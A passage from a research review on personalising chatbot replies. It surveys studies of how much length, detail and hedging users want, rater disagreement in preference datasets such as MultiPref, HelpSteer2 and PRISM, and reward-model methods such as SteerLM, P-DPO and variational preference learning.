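That request was part of the second of two studies. In the first, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each person saw 20 questions, drawn at random from a list of 60 that someone might ask a chatbot, and said whether they wanted a personalised answer to each. The researchers defined personalisation as automatic customisation that the user had not asked for in the prompt, based on what the chatbot already knew or had inferred.

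The share of people who wanted personalisation varied widely between questions. It was 66% for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and 21% for each of two questions about Python code. On average, the share was higher for subjective questions than for objective ones (48% against 34%), and higher for advice than for information (49% against 35%).

Participants also disagreed about the same question, since a third did not want a personalised answer about dinner. When the researchers asked participants to write a rule for the chatbot, 264 of the 1,200 told it not to personalise work topics, and 109 told it to personalise *only* work topics. Only 34 wanted it to always personalise, and 7 wanted it never to. Many rules were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

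The survey was not about length. Participants who wanted personalisation could say what it should draw on, and communication preferences were one example under "other characteristics". A programmer who wants no personalisation in an answer about Python may have been thinking of gender or age, and might still like the chatbot to remember to send code without commentary. Still, the survey is a reason not to read written instructions too broadly. Someone who writes "Keep it short" may mean it for work but not for a question about dinner, and few people spell out such limits.

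In the second study, 800 people pasted 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalisation switched on, and sent back the replies. Seven of the questions matched questions in the survey and asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts and cuisines. Wang and colleagues measured personalisation as the share of recommendations that were outside the five most common answers. By this measure, the chatbots generally personalised more than people said they wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. For cuisines, 378 of 387 people got both Italian and Mexican.

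The comparison is rough. A chatbot that picked films at random would score as highly personalised, and the share of people who want personalisation can't be compared directly with the share of recommendations that are unusual. The measure also covers only what the chatbots recommended, so it would miss a difference in answer length if two people were recommended the same five cuisines.

### Too long and not detailed enough

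Surveys are more informative about how much detail people want when respondents can react to actual answers. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 US caregivers of children to judge answers about children's infections. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had answered 40 questions in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver rated two answers to each of three questions, for a total of 1,146 ratings.

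Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated the importance of eight qualities, and they rated accuracy and credibility highest. After they read the answers, usefulness, meaning help with what to do next, was the best predictor of their overall satisfaction. Each additional point for usefulness on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. As in PRISM, what people called important beforehand imperfectly predicted how they judged particular replies.

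The study also separated thoroughness (depth) from comprehensiveness (the number of aspects covered). Each additional point for thoroughness multiplied the odds of higher satisfaction by 2.15, while comprehensiveness had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.33). The two ideas overlap, so some of the effect attributed to thoroughness may belong to comprehensiveness. But the caregivers' comments support the distinction. They wanted a specific action, a time limit or a reason, and many disliked having to search for it in a long answer.

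Of 415 negative comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or did not get to the point, and 116 were about answers that lacked detail. The same caregiver could make both complaints, because the answers differed in style and a formal one might seem too long and a brief one too thin. Huang and colleagues found that people who complained about missing detail often wanted one particular kind of information: practical steps, a credible source or the reasoning behind the advice. An answer could supply any of these and still be short. Some caregivers suggested that the chatbot give a concise answer first and let the reader ask for more.

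Some indirect evidence suggests that there are lasting differences between people. Caregivers agreed less about an answer's thoroughness (0.47 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) than about its accuracy (0.64). They also differed considerably in overall satisfaction, after accounting for their ratings of the eight qualities. This second difference mostly shows that some people rate more generously, and they may have no particular preference about length.

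### Do personality and expertise predict the preference?

If a known trait predicted how much text a person wanted, a system could make a reasonable first guess about a new user. One candidate is need for cognition, psychologists' term for the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking. Another is expertise, since a beginner may need explanations that a specialist would skip.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, reviewed such evidence while designing MemPABench, a test of whether AI assistants remember how users like to be helped. They expect people with a high need for cognition to prefer detailed replies, because such people enjoy complex tasks more. The studies they cite offer little support for this prediction. In a 2019 experiment with a music recommender, some people high in need for cognition called the system's explanations unnecessary. When participants could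 open a chart explaining each song, those low in need for cognition felt more confident in their playlists and those high in it felt less confident.

The closest test of whether personality predicts preferred answer length is *Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022), a study of voice assistants. In it, 72 people made eight requests to an assistant and heard either full sentences or shorter replies. They found the short replies about as useful and likeable as the full sentences, and more efficient, especially after commands. According to Li and colleagues, the study also found that personality did not predict which length a person preferred.

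This null result is only modest evidence. With 72 people, a correlation has to be about 0.32 to have an 80% chance of reaching the usual standard of significance, and many links between personality and taste are weaker than that. The replies also differed little in length. They differed mainly in wording, roughly as "18 degrees" differs from "It is 18 degrees outside at the moment". A trait that doesn't predict which of these someone prefers could still predict whether they want 50 words or 400 on a screen.

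People may want longer or shorter answers from the same voice assistant depending on the subject and who they are with. Rey et al. (2024) tested minimal, keyword and full-sentence answers to personal health questions with 82 participants, who greatly preferred full sentences. This contrasts with the results of Haas and colleagues and suggests that what people ask about can matter at least as much as who is asking. Li and colleagues describe a scenario study in which a wordier restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision if they were dining with friends, but not if they were dining alone.

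Expertise has better support as a predictor, at least for explanation. In one experiment in the same review, a chatbot that advised on laptops added a one-sentence explanation to each technical term. Novices felt that they learned more, and experts rated the two versions about the same. In another, readers new to a subject found plain-language research summaries easier and more valuable, while readers who knew the subject rated all versions about equally. The extra explanation helped some readers at little apparent cost to the others, which is an argument for including it by default. (Older experiments on learning are less comforting, because guidance that helps beginners sometimes hinders more experienced learners.)

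In both of the recent experiments, how much explanation people wanted depended on their knowledge of the particular topic. The preference therefore depends partly on the task, and a single setting for each person would miss this.

Preferences for detail might differ most in medicine, since some patients want to know everything about an illness and others would rather not. Psychologists call people monitors if they look for information when they feel threatened, and blunters if they look for distraction. Li and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which students taking a test could look at a light that showed how well they were doing. Most high monitors said the light comforted them, while about half of the low monitors said it made them tense or broke their concentration. If patients react in the same way, an extra paragraph about risks could reassure one reader and frighten another. But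 the light gave students information about themselves, and the experiment did not vary how much text they had to read.

Occupation and demographics might also predict preferences. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave 327 office workers sliders that changed how a chatbot wrote while they talked to it. People in technical jobs wanted a less human-like chatbot than people in business jobs did. Preferences also varied considerably between the seven applications tested, from coding to wellbeing. The sliders controlled formality, personification, empathy, sociability and humour, but not length. A length slider would avoid a weakness of ordinary surveys, because people would see a shorter answer before saying whether they wanted one.

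### Hedging

Some people who write instructions for an AI ask it to admit uncertainty. One of the twenty topic groups in PRISM-X combined this request with one for consistent answers. However, it is easier to approve of honest uncertainty in the abstract than to enjoy a reply full of qualifications.

The caregivers' reactions to disclaimers depended largely on the level of risk. Huang and colleagues found that people welcomed a reminder to consult a professional when an answer dealt with doses or serious symptoms, but some found it redundant or patronising when the answer gave only basic facts. One said that repeated disclaimers reduced confidence in the advice by making every answer sound equally uncertain. Only 23 of the 443 positive comments praised disclaimers and 18 of the 415 negative ones objected to them, so disclaimers were a minor concern compared with length. A chatbot that matched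 its disclaimers to the risk might satisfy both groups without knowing anything about the user.

A 2023 study of science news gives clearer evidence that people differ. Ratcliff and Wicke used a new scale to measure how much readers liked to hear about scientific uncertainty, then showed them stories that did or did not disclose it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, disclosure had no overall effect, but readers who scored high on the scale trusted the scientists more when the story mentioned uncertainty, while low scorers found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. The null result for hedging in the PRISM-X ratings could hide a similar split, but the science-news study does not establish this, because a chatbot's uncertainty usually concerns its own answer.

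Two experiments with language models, also in the review by Li and colleagues, measured people's reactions to hedged answers but not their traits. In one, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, and their own final answers became more accurate. In the other, people playing a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had added hedges or expressions of certainty. The hedges in both experiments were unrelated to whether the model was right. People who disliked them may have objected because they carried no information, and might accept hedges that reliably marked doubtful answers.

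## What choices by identifiable raters show

When people choose between actual replies, they often disagree about how much detail a reply should contain. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had at first published only combined labels. Both datasets consist of pairs of replies, mostly to requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four people judged each pair, choosing a reply or calling a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

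A pair of replies counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who thought it significantly better than the other.

Overall agreement between raters was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related release, but NVIDIA filtered that release for agreement, as it later did with HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters also compared replies directly instead of scoring them one at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

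### Why raters disagreed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four groups: unclear requests, response style, refusals and errors. Verbosity, a matter of style, was the most common cause in both datasets, at 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format came next in HelpSteer2, at 32%. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the shares add up to about 160%.

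If those shares hold for all diverging pairs, disagreement over verbosity played some part in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because each share is based on a hundred cases or fewer, so 38% could easily be 28% or 48%. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations. When three of them independently labelled 50 more cases from each dataset, they agreed moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

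In this taxonomy, verbosity means the preferred level of detail, explanation or examples, so the category covers detail more than length. Zhang and colleagues' example shows how hard the two are to separate. Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed about whether a 356-word reply that listed factors to consider was better than a 53-word reply. The short reply opens with the remark that the choice depends on personal preference, so a rater might have rejected it for being non-committal rather than for its length.

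### How reward models score divided pairs

If raters disagree about a pair, a reward model should ideally give the two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every individual judgement, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. They measured how often a randomly chosen pair that strongly divided raters had a smaller gap in reward than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Their models scored between 44% and 49%, and two large publicly available reward models scored 49% and 40% on MultiPref.

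Training on majority choices was bound to cause some overconfidence, since it treats a three-to-one vote as unanimous. Training on every judgement should have corrected this, but it made the model less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average predicted probability that a rater would choose the better reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The model still could not predict which pairs would divide raters. In the 60/40 example in the theory section, the pooled reward matched the 58% vote because everyone judged the same two kinds of reply. A real reward model has to predict how close the vote would be for replies that nobody has judged, and these models did this poorly.

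Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a range of rewards for each reply, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' model does. It identified divided pairs 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred reply about as accurately as the ordinary models did. With Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method, the scores were 55% and 57%, and the model picked the preferred reply less accurately.

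Language models used as judges also often pick a winner even when raters disagree. With one widely used judging prompt, they picked a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of those on which raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

### Divided pairs and consistent people

Suppose four people each judge the same 100 pairs of one long and one short reply, and every pair splits them two against two. Two of them could always prefer the long reply while the other two always prefer the short one. Alternatively, each person could prefer long replies on half of the subjects and short replies on the rest, with the two who prefer the long reply changing from subject to subject. The splits are the same in both cases, but the raters have a general preference for longer or shorter replies only in the first.

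Raters can also disagree by chance, as in the rice example. If one reply was much longer, a researcher looking for a reason afterwards would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than error, because most have a sensible explanation. That makes taste a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that a rater will have the same taste on the next question.

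Zhang and colleagues analysed disagreement by pair rather than by person, so their analysis does not show whether individual raters consistently prefer longer or shorter replies. A simple test would count how often each person picked the longer of two replies that differed clearly in length. The 189 MultiPref raters judged about 225 examples each, and roughly 1,000 HelpSteer2 raters judged about 75 each. If length made no difference to anyone, chance would give those percentages a standard deviation of 3.3 points for people with 225 such pairs and 5.8 points for people with 75. A much wider spread, after accounting for differences in the pairs people judged, would mean that some raters consistently lean towards longer or shorter replies.

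### PRISM and its 50-word limit

PRISM links every rating to a participant. After the survey, people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated 68,371 replies, or about 46 for each person surveyed. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that, as in the survey, participants could not see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes a reply good, so that people could follow their own tastes.

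However, the PRISM researchers instructed the models to keep each reply to 50 words or fewer, partly to avoid tiring participants and partly to stop length from confounding the ratings. This made sense for a project about values and cultural differences, but participants who would rather read 400 words than 50 had no way to show it. The ratings might reveal a preference for 45 words over 20, but that is little evidence about longer replies, because a person may dislike both very short and very long ones. A personalised reward model that predicts PRISM ratings well must have learned mostly about something other than preferred length.

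PRISM is more useful for studying detail within a fixed length. It may also help with studying hedging, because the researchers asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects, where a model may take a side or avoid doing so. The first ratings in each conversation are the most informative about style, because the replies came from different models. The two replies at each later turn came from one model, so they were more alike and received closer scores.

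At the end of each conversation, participants also described their ideal interaction and what had been missing. Their comments averaged 29 words and covered both content and style. A participant who found 50 words too few could have said so there, so the comments are a better source than the ratings for views about length.

### Datasets in which length varies

HelpSteer3 has the opposite limitation. Its replies vary greatly in length (average 1,695 characters, standard deviation 1,253), but under its guidelines, raters should not let length influence most choices. Its five-point verbosity scale describes the reply, not what the rater likes. Padding counts against clarity, and missing information against completeness. Raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two replies that seem equally good. They must also avoid phrases such as "I think that" when justifying a choice.

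A HelpSteer3 rater who enjoys long replies has instructions not to act on that taste, and a rater who usually picks the shorter of two similar replies may only be following the rules. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that 31.2% of the written justifications contained a word about length or detail. The share was higher for coding tasks (38.0%), probably because the guidelines for those tasks include checking whether the code has enough comments. The researchers searched only for common words, so the true shares are probably higher. But their list combines "concise" and "short" with "detailed" and "thorough", so we can't tell from the totals which way people leaned or whether they were thinking of length or of detail.

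Differences between raters can also come from how contractors train them. One company supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and they mostly gave firm judgements. Another supplied the raters for tasks in other languages, and they more often called a reply only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may explain this, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the replies closer in quality.

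NVIDIA originally published only the average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added the individual ones. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) urge other dataset creators to do the same in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. An average helpfulness score of 3 could come from five people who all gave a 3, or from a mixture of 1s and 5s, and only the individual scores show which. To learn whether the people who gave the 1s generally dislike long replies, one would also need an identifier for each rater that stays the same across pairs.

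Community Alignment is closer to the crossed design needed to study individual taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the dataset, reports that at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and that the large amount of data per rater makes the dataset especially suitable for research on personalisation. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English.

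Drafts from one language model tend to be alike, so people with different tastes have little to disagree about. To get more varied replies for the dataset, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling. Similarity is also a problem when studying length, because if every draft has about 300 words, nobody can show a preference for 50. More variety helps, though long and short replies may then differ in content and tone as well.

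Statistics can partly make up for that. One approach gives each person *i* their own weight on each measured property of a reply:

$$r_i(A) - r_i(B) = \sum_k (w_k + u_{ik})\,\big[f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big].$$

Here the properties $f_k$ might be length, detail and hedging. All raters share the weight $w_k$, and $u_{ik}$ is how far person *i* departs from it. Someone who likes detail but dislikes length would have a positive departure for detail and a negative one for length. Long replies usually contain more detail, which makes the two weights hard to estimate separately. If the differences in length and in detail correlate at 0.8 across pairs, estimating either weight with a given precision takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as if they were uncorrelated.

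Researchers must also decide which properties to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues address this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) by learning interpretable descriptions of preference data. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that such work assumes raters have underlying preferences to describe. A statistical model will produce a weight on length even for a rater who answered at random, so the weight is meaningful only if it helps predict that rater's other choices.

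Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried something similar with groups of raters, using comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset has unusually many comparisons per person, with 40 identified workers making nearly 2,000 each in the training portion alone. The researchers sorted 21 of the workers into two groups by their learned embeddings, the numbers the model used to represent each person, and trained a reward model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one pooled model. Since guessing would get 50%, none of the models had learned much. The groups may also be accidental, because different workers looked most alike when the embeddings had sixteen numbers instead of eight. The researchers did not examine length separately.

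### Whether recorded choices are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to make the strongest case for doubting that such choices reveal lasting tastes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A rater who has to choose between replies of 120 and 150 words may well pick one without preferring it.

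People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone comparing a short and a long answer about a medicine might choose the long one while thinking about side effects and the short one while thinking about the next dose. Ghafouri and colleagues see some value in such a choice because it shows what the person takes into account, but it may not predict what that person will want next time. They distinguish constructed preferences and non-attitudes from measurement artefacts, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale, and from genuine preferences, which they consider the only kind that calls for personalisation. They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and correcting tasks that cause artefacts.

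They propose four ways of checking recorded judgements, each of which needs a different kind of data:

| Check | Data needed | What a failure suggests | Existing data that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same item later | Repeated items across sessions | A non-attitude | PRISM, through accidental repeats |
| Reword the item | Equivalent items in different words | A preference constructed on the spot | PluriHarms, for ratings of harm |
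| Change the order | Randomised presentation | A rater taking the first acceptable option | HelpSteer3, for raters as a group |
| Compare related items | Several items per theme and records of who rated them | Different readings of the criterion | PRISM and Community Alignment |

For answer length, a researcher could combine the first three checks by showing people the same short and long replies again a week later, in the opposite order and with the question slightly reworded.

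The repeats in PRISM are less well controlled. Some participants sent the same message more than once and got the same reply from the same model. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical items differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be measurement artefacts and only one to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

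The 57% is a share of cases chosen because they were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that over half of PRISM's ratings are meaningless. In a wider set of 683 similar or identical pairs, 136 (20%) differed by 15 points or more. That rate is uncertain, because Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For both figures to be right, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by an average of about 59 points or more, but the 44 identical pairs among them differed by an average of 35.

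PRISM also wasn't designed to test stability. The task took participants 70 minutes on average, so most repeats probably came minutes apart, and the other replies on the screen may have changed in between. A greeting might seem fine next to three similar greetings and poor next to a friendlier one. Inconsistent slider ratings can also exaggerate how inconsistent people's choices are, because a person could move their ratings up or down by 20 points during a session and still place the shorter reply above the longer one every time.

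The researchers' method of sorting cases suits values better than length. They treated a large swing in ratings as a non-attitude if the content offered no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency about generic content ended up in that category. One of their examples is an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), which one participant rated 89 and 15. The explanation raises no question of values, but a reader could easily have a firm view about how long it should be.

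One of the constructed preferences concerns hedging. A model declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one participant rated its reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. If many people react like this, a setting that always reduced hedging would please them only some of the time.

Their other test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. The researchers report that inconsistency persisted even among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted hardly any of it, so a developer couldn't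 use them to screen out inconsistent raters. However, these were judgements about dangerous requests, and people may be more or less consistent about how much text they like to read.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, and that someone who picks the same option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They also concede that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent judgements improves the reward models trained on the rest.

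Even consistent choices would not be enough to show what length of answer a rater personally prefers. Raters may understand "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another taking it to mean easy to act on. A rater with the first understanding might choose the longer reply every time, even when the comparison is repeated, reworded or shown in a different order, because they think the task requires it. That rater may still want short answers from their own chatbot.

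## How reward models are made to depend on the user

The Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier has no term for the person choosing. Developers can account for that person by giving the reward model a third input. In an attribute-conditioned reward model, this input is a stated target, such as low verbosity, and everyone who states the same target gets the same scores. In a personalised reward model, it is typically a record of one user's earlier choices, from which the system must infer what that user wants.

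### Stating the target

SteerLM, a method from 2023, lets users specify attributes of a reply, such as its verbosity, in the prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023), the paper on NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, describes how people score replies on several attributes, including verbosity, which runs from 0 (terse) to 4 (wordy). Developers train an attribute prediction model on these scores and use it to label the replies in another dataset. They then train the chatbot to reproduce each reply from its prompt and labels. After this training, a user can ask for a terse reply by setting verbosity to 0.

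This training teaches the chatbot to imitate labelled replies, but nothing in it checks that the chatbot's own replies match the requested labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, that adds a correction. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of writing reply *y* to prompt *x* when the user requests attributes *a* is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y).$$

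The first factor is the probability of the reply when no attributes are requested. The second is the probability, estimated by the attribute prediction model, that the reply has the requested attributes. Developers sample several replies from the original SteerLM model and train it to bring its probabilities closer to this ideal.

Some targets are impossible to meet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no such summary, and SteerLM's behaviour is then hard to predict. Their own method, directional preference alignment, asks for a trade-off instead of a level. The user states a direction, which is a pair of numbers $(v_1, v_2)$ whose squares add up to 1, and the reward is

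$$R(x, v, y) = v_1\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + v_2\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y).$$

Suppose a short reply scores 60 for helpfulness and 30 for verbosity, and a long one scores 75 and 60. For a user who cares only about helpfulness, the direction is (1, 0) and the long reply wins 75 to 60. The direction (0.8, −0.6) weights helpfulness by 0.8 and verbosity by −0.6, so the short reply wins 30 to 24. Whatever the direction, one of the available replies scores highest, so a user can't ask for an impossible combination of scores.

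To train the chatbot, Wang and colleagues drew five random directions for each prompt. The chatbot wrote 16 replies for each direction, and the researchers kept the reply with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on these replies, with the direction written into its instructions, and repeated the process for four rounds.

None of the directions rewarded verbosity. The researchers saw no need to, because helpfulness and verbosity scores are positively correlated and training for helpfulness already lengthens replies. As a result, no setting suits a user who wants more explanation than the most "helpful" reply contains. A direction that appears to reward only helpfulness may also partly reward length, because the helpfulness scores came from GPT-4, and language models used as judges sometimes prefer the wordier of two equally good answers.

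Another approach trains separate chatbots for opposite tastes and mixes them. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used three pairs of tastes: concise or very informative, suitable for a young child or for a PhD student, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 played the raters. For a user who wants concise, friendly answers at PhD level, the method takes a weighted average of the parameters of three trained models:

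$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_{\text{concise}} + w_2\theta_{\text{expert}} + w_3\theta_{\text{friendly}}, \qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1.$$

Mixing the models needs no further training, because models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be averaged without losing their separate abilities. With three pairs of tastes, six models cover all eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024. But the developer has to store every model and mix a new one for each combination. Jang and colleagues always took one taste from each pair, so their results don't show whether mixing the concise and informative models equally would produce answers of medium length.

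A more recent method tests that kind of dial. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, starts from the problem that a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the effects of two separately trained changes may interfere when added together. The method trains each change in a linear approximation of the network around its starting parameters θ<sub>0</sub>, where effects add exactly. One direction comes from 6,000 comparisons for helpfulness and the other from 6,000 for verbosity, and the user's setting is

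$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1 \tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2 \tau_{\text{verb}}.$$

When Erdogan multiplied the verbosity direction by up to five, models that combined ordinary fine-tuning changes sometimes lost much of their helpfulness, while the linear version changed smoothly. The evidence is limited because the model had only one billion parameters, and the reward model built for directional preference alignment scored its written replies on only 100 prompts.

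### Learning an embedding for each user

All of these methods need someone to choose the numbers. Many users couldn't say whether they want a verbosity of −0.3 or −0.6, though they could say which of two replies they prefer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, propose a method called P-DPO that learns from such choices. It gives each user an embedding and places it before the prompt, in the same numerical form that the model uses for words. In the simplest version, the embedding of user *i* is

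$$e_i = e_0 + o_i,$$

where *e*<sub>0</sub> is a generic embedding that represents what users have in common, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is that user's departure from it.

Each user's embedding takes up the space of ten tokens. In the Llama model that PRISM-X used, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, so learning a separate embedding for each user would mean learning 40,960 numbers per person, and PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person. To reduce that number, a second version builds every embedding from a shared set of components and learns only how much weight each user gives to each component. With ten components, each user needs only ten weights. Kirk and colleagues used this second version in PRISM-X.

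P-DPO extends direct preference optimisation, so it has no separate reward model. Let *A* be the chosen reply, *B* the rejected one, π the chatbot in training and π<sub>0</sub> the starting model. For an embedding *e*, define

$$\ell(e) = \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x, e)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x, e)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right).$$

Training then maximises, over all recorded choices,

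$$\alpha\,\ell(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0).$$

The training loss counts each choice twice, once with the chooser's own embedding and once with the generic one. The first term fits the model to that person's preferences, and the second maintains a good shared default for people it has no data on. If the first term's weight, α, were 0, the method would reduce to pooled training. Li and colleagues weighted the two terms equally in their tests with simulated preferences. A new user gets the generic embedding and can also supply a written description of their preferences. To get their own embedding, they would have to make some choices and the developer would have to train the model further.

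In one test, which was about length, Li and colleagues took ten workers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries and replaced the real choices with simulated ones, so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the chatbot wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. With the generic embedding, its summaries were about as long as those of a pooled model.

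Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best, and the training data contained no empty summaries. The test shows that an embedding can store a preference about length. But the simulated workers cared only about length, so no loss of content could outweigh a further cut. A real reader who picks 50 words over 300 doesn't want an empty summary. With real readers, the model would need examples of replies that were too short before it could learn when to stop shortening them.

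### Inferring a type from a few choices

P-DPO has no quick way to learn about someone new from their first few choices. In a simple case, the inference can be done by hand. Take the 60/40 example from the theory section, in which 40% of users prefer short replies and everyone picks the length they prefer 90% of the time. A new user picks a short reply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user prefers short replies rises to

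$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 86\%.$$

If the user picks the short reply again in a second pair, it becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9^2}{0.4 \times 0.9^2 + 0.6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.324}{0.330} \approx 98\%.$$

The odds that the user prefers short replies start at 2 to 3. Each choice of a short reply multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 6 to 1 after one choice and 54 to 1 after two. Each choice of a long reply divides them by 9. If people picked the length they prefer only 80% of the time, each short choice would multiply the odds by 4, and the probabilities after one and two short choices would be 73% and 91%. At 60%, they would be 50% and 60%.

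This calculation requires knowing the types of user in advance. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a model to discover the types and make the inference itself. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons, including which reply the user chose in each. It outputs a probability distribution over a list of numbers *z* that stands for the user's taste. A second network scores replies given *z*, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

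$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x, A, z) - r(x, B, z)\big).$$

Developers train both networks together. For each user *u* with comparisons $D_u$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(A \succ B \mid x, z)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big],$$

where $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the encoder's distribution, *A* is the chosen reply and *B* the rejected one. The first term is high when *z* helps to predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty, with strength κ, for moving away from *p*(*z*), a standard bell curve that is the same for everybody. It plays the part of the 40% in the hand calculation, since it keeps the estimate near what is typical unless the user's choices justify a change.

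The training data only needs to record which comparisons came from the same person. The model can then adapt to a new user from a few comparisons, without retraining. The encoder also estimates uncertainty, so the system can choose the most informative pair for the user to judge. However, the model may learn much larger rewards for some users than for others, which disrupts the training of a chatbot meant to serve them all. Poddar and colleagues therefore adapted a pairwise classification method that keeps everyone's rewards on a similar scale.

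With this method, the scoring network can learn to ignore *z*. Kim and Kim give two reasons. First, human choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so *z* is unreliable early in training and the network learns not to use it. Second, the network also sees the whole prompt and both replies, which are often enough to fit the training data. The penalty adds to the problem because it is smallest when every user has the same distribution. In a test on a simple dataset about pets, the encoder stopped distinguishing users when it was built on a model with eight billion parameters, but not on one with three billion.

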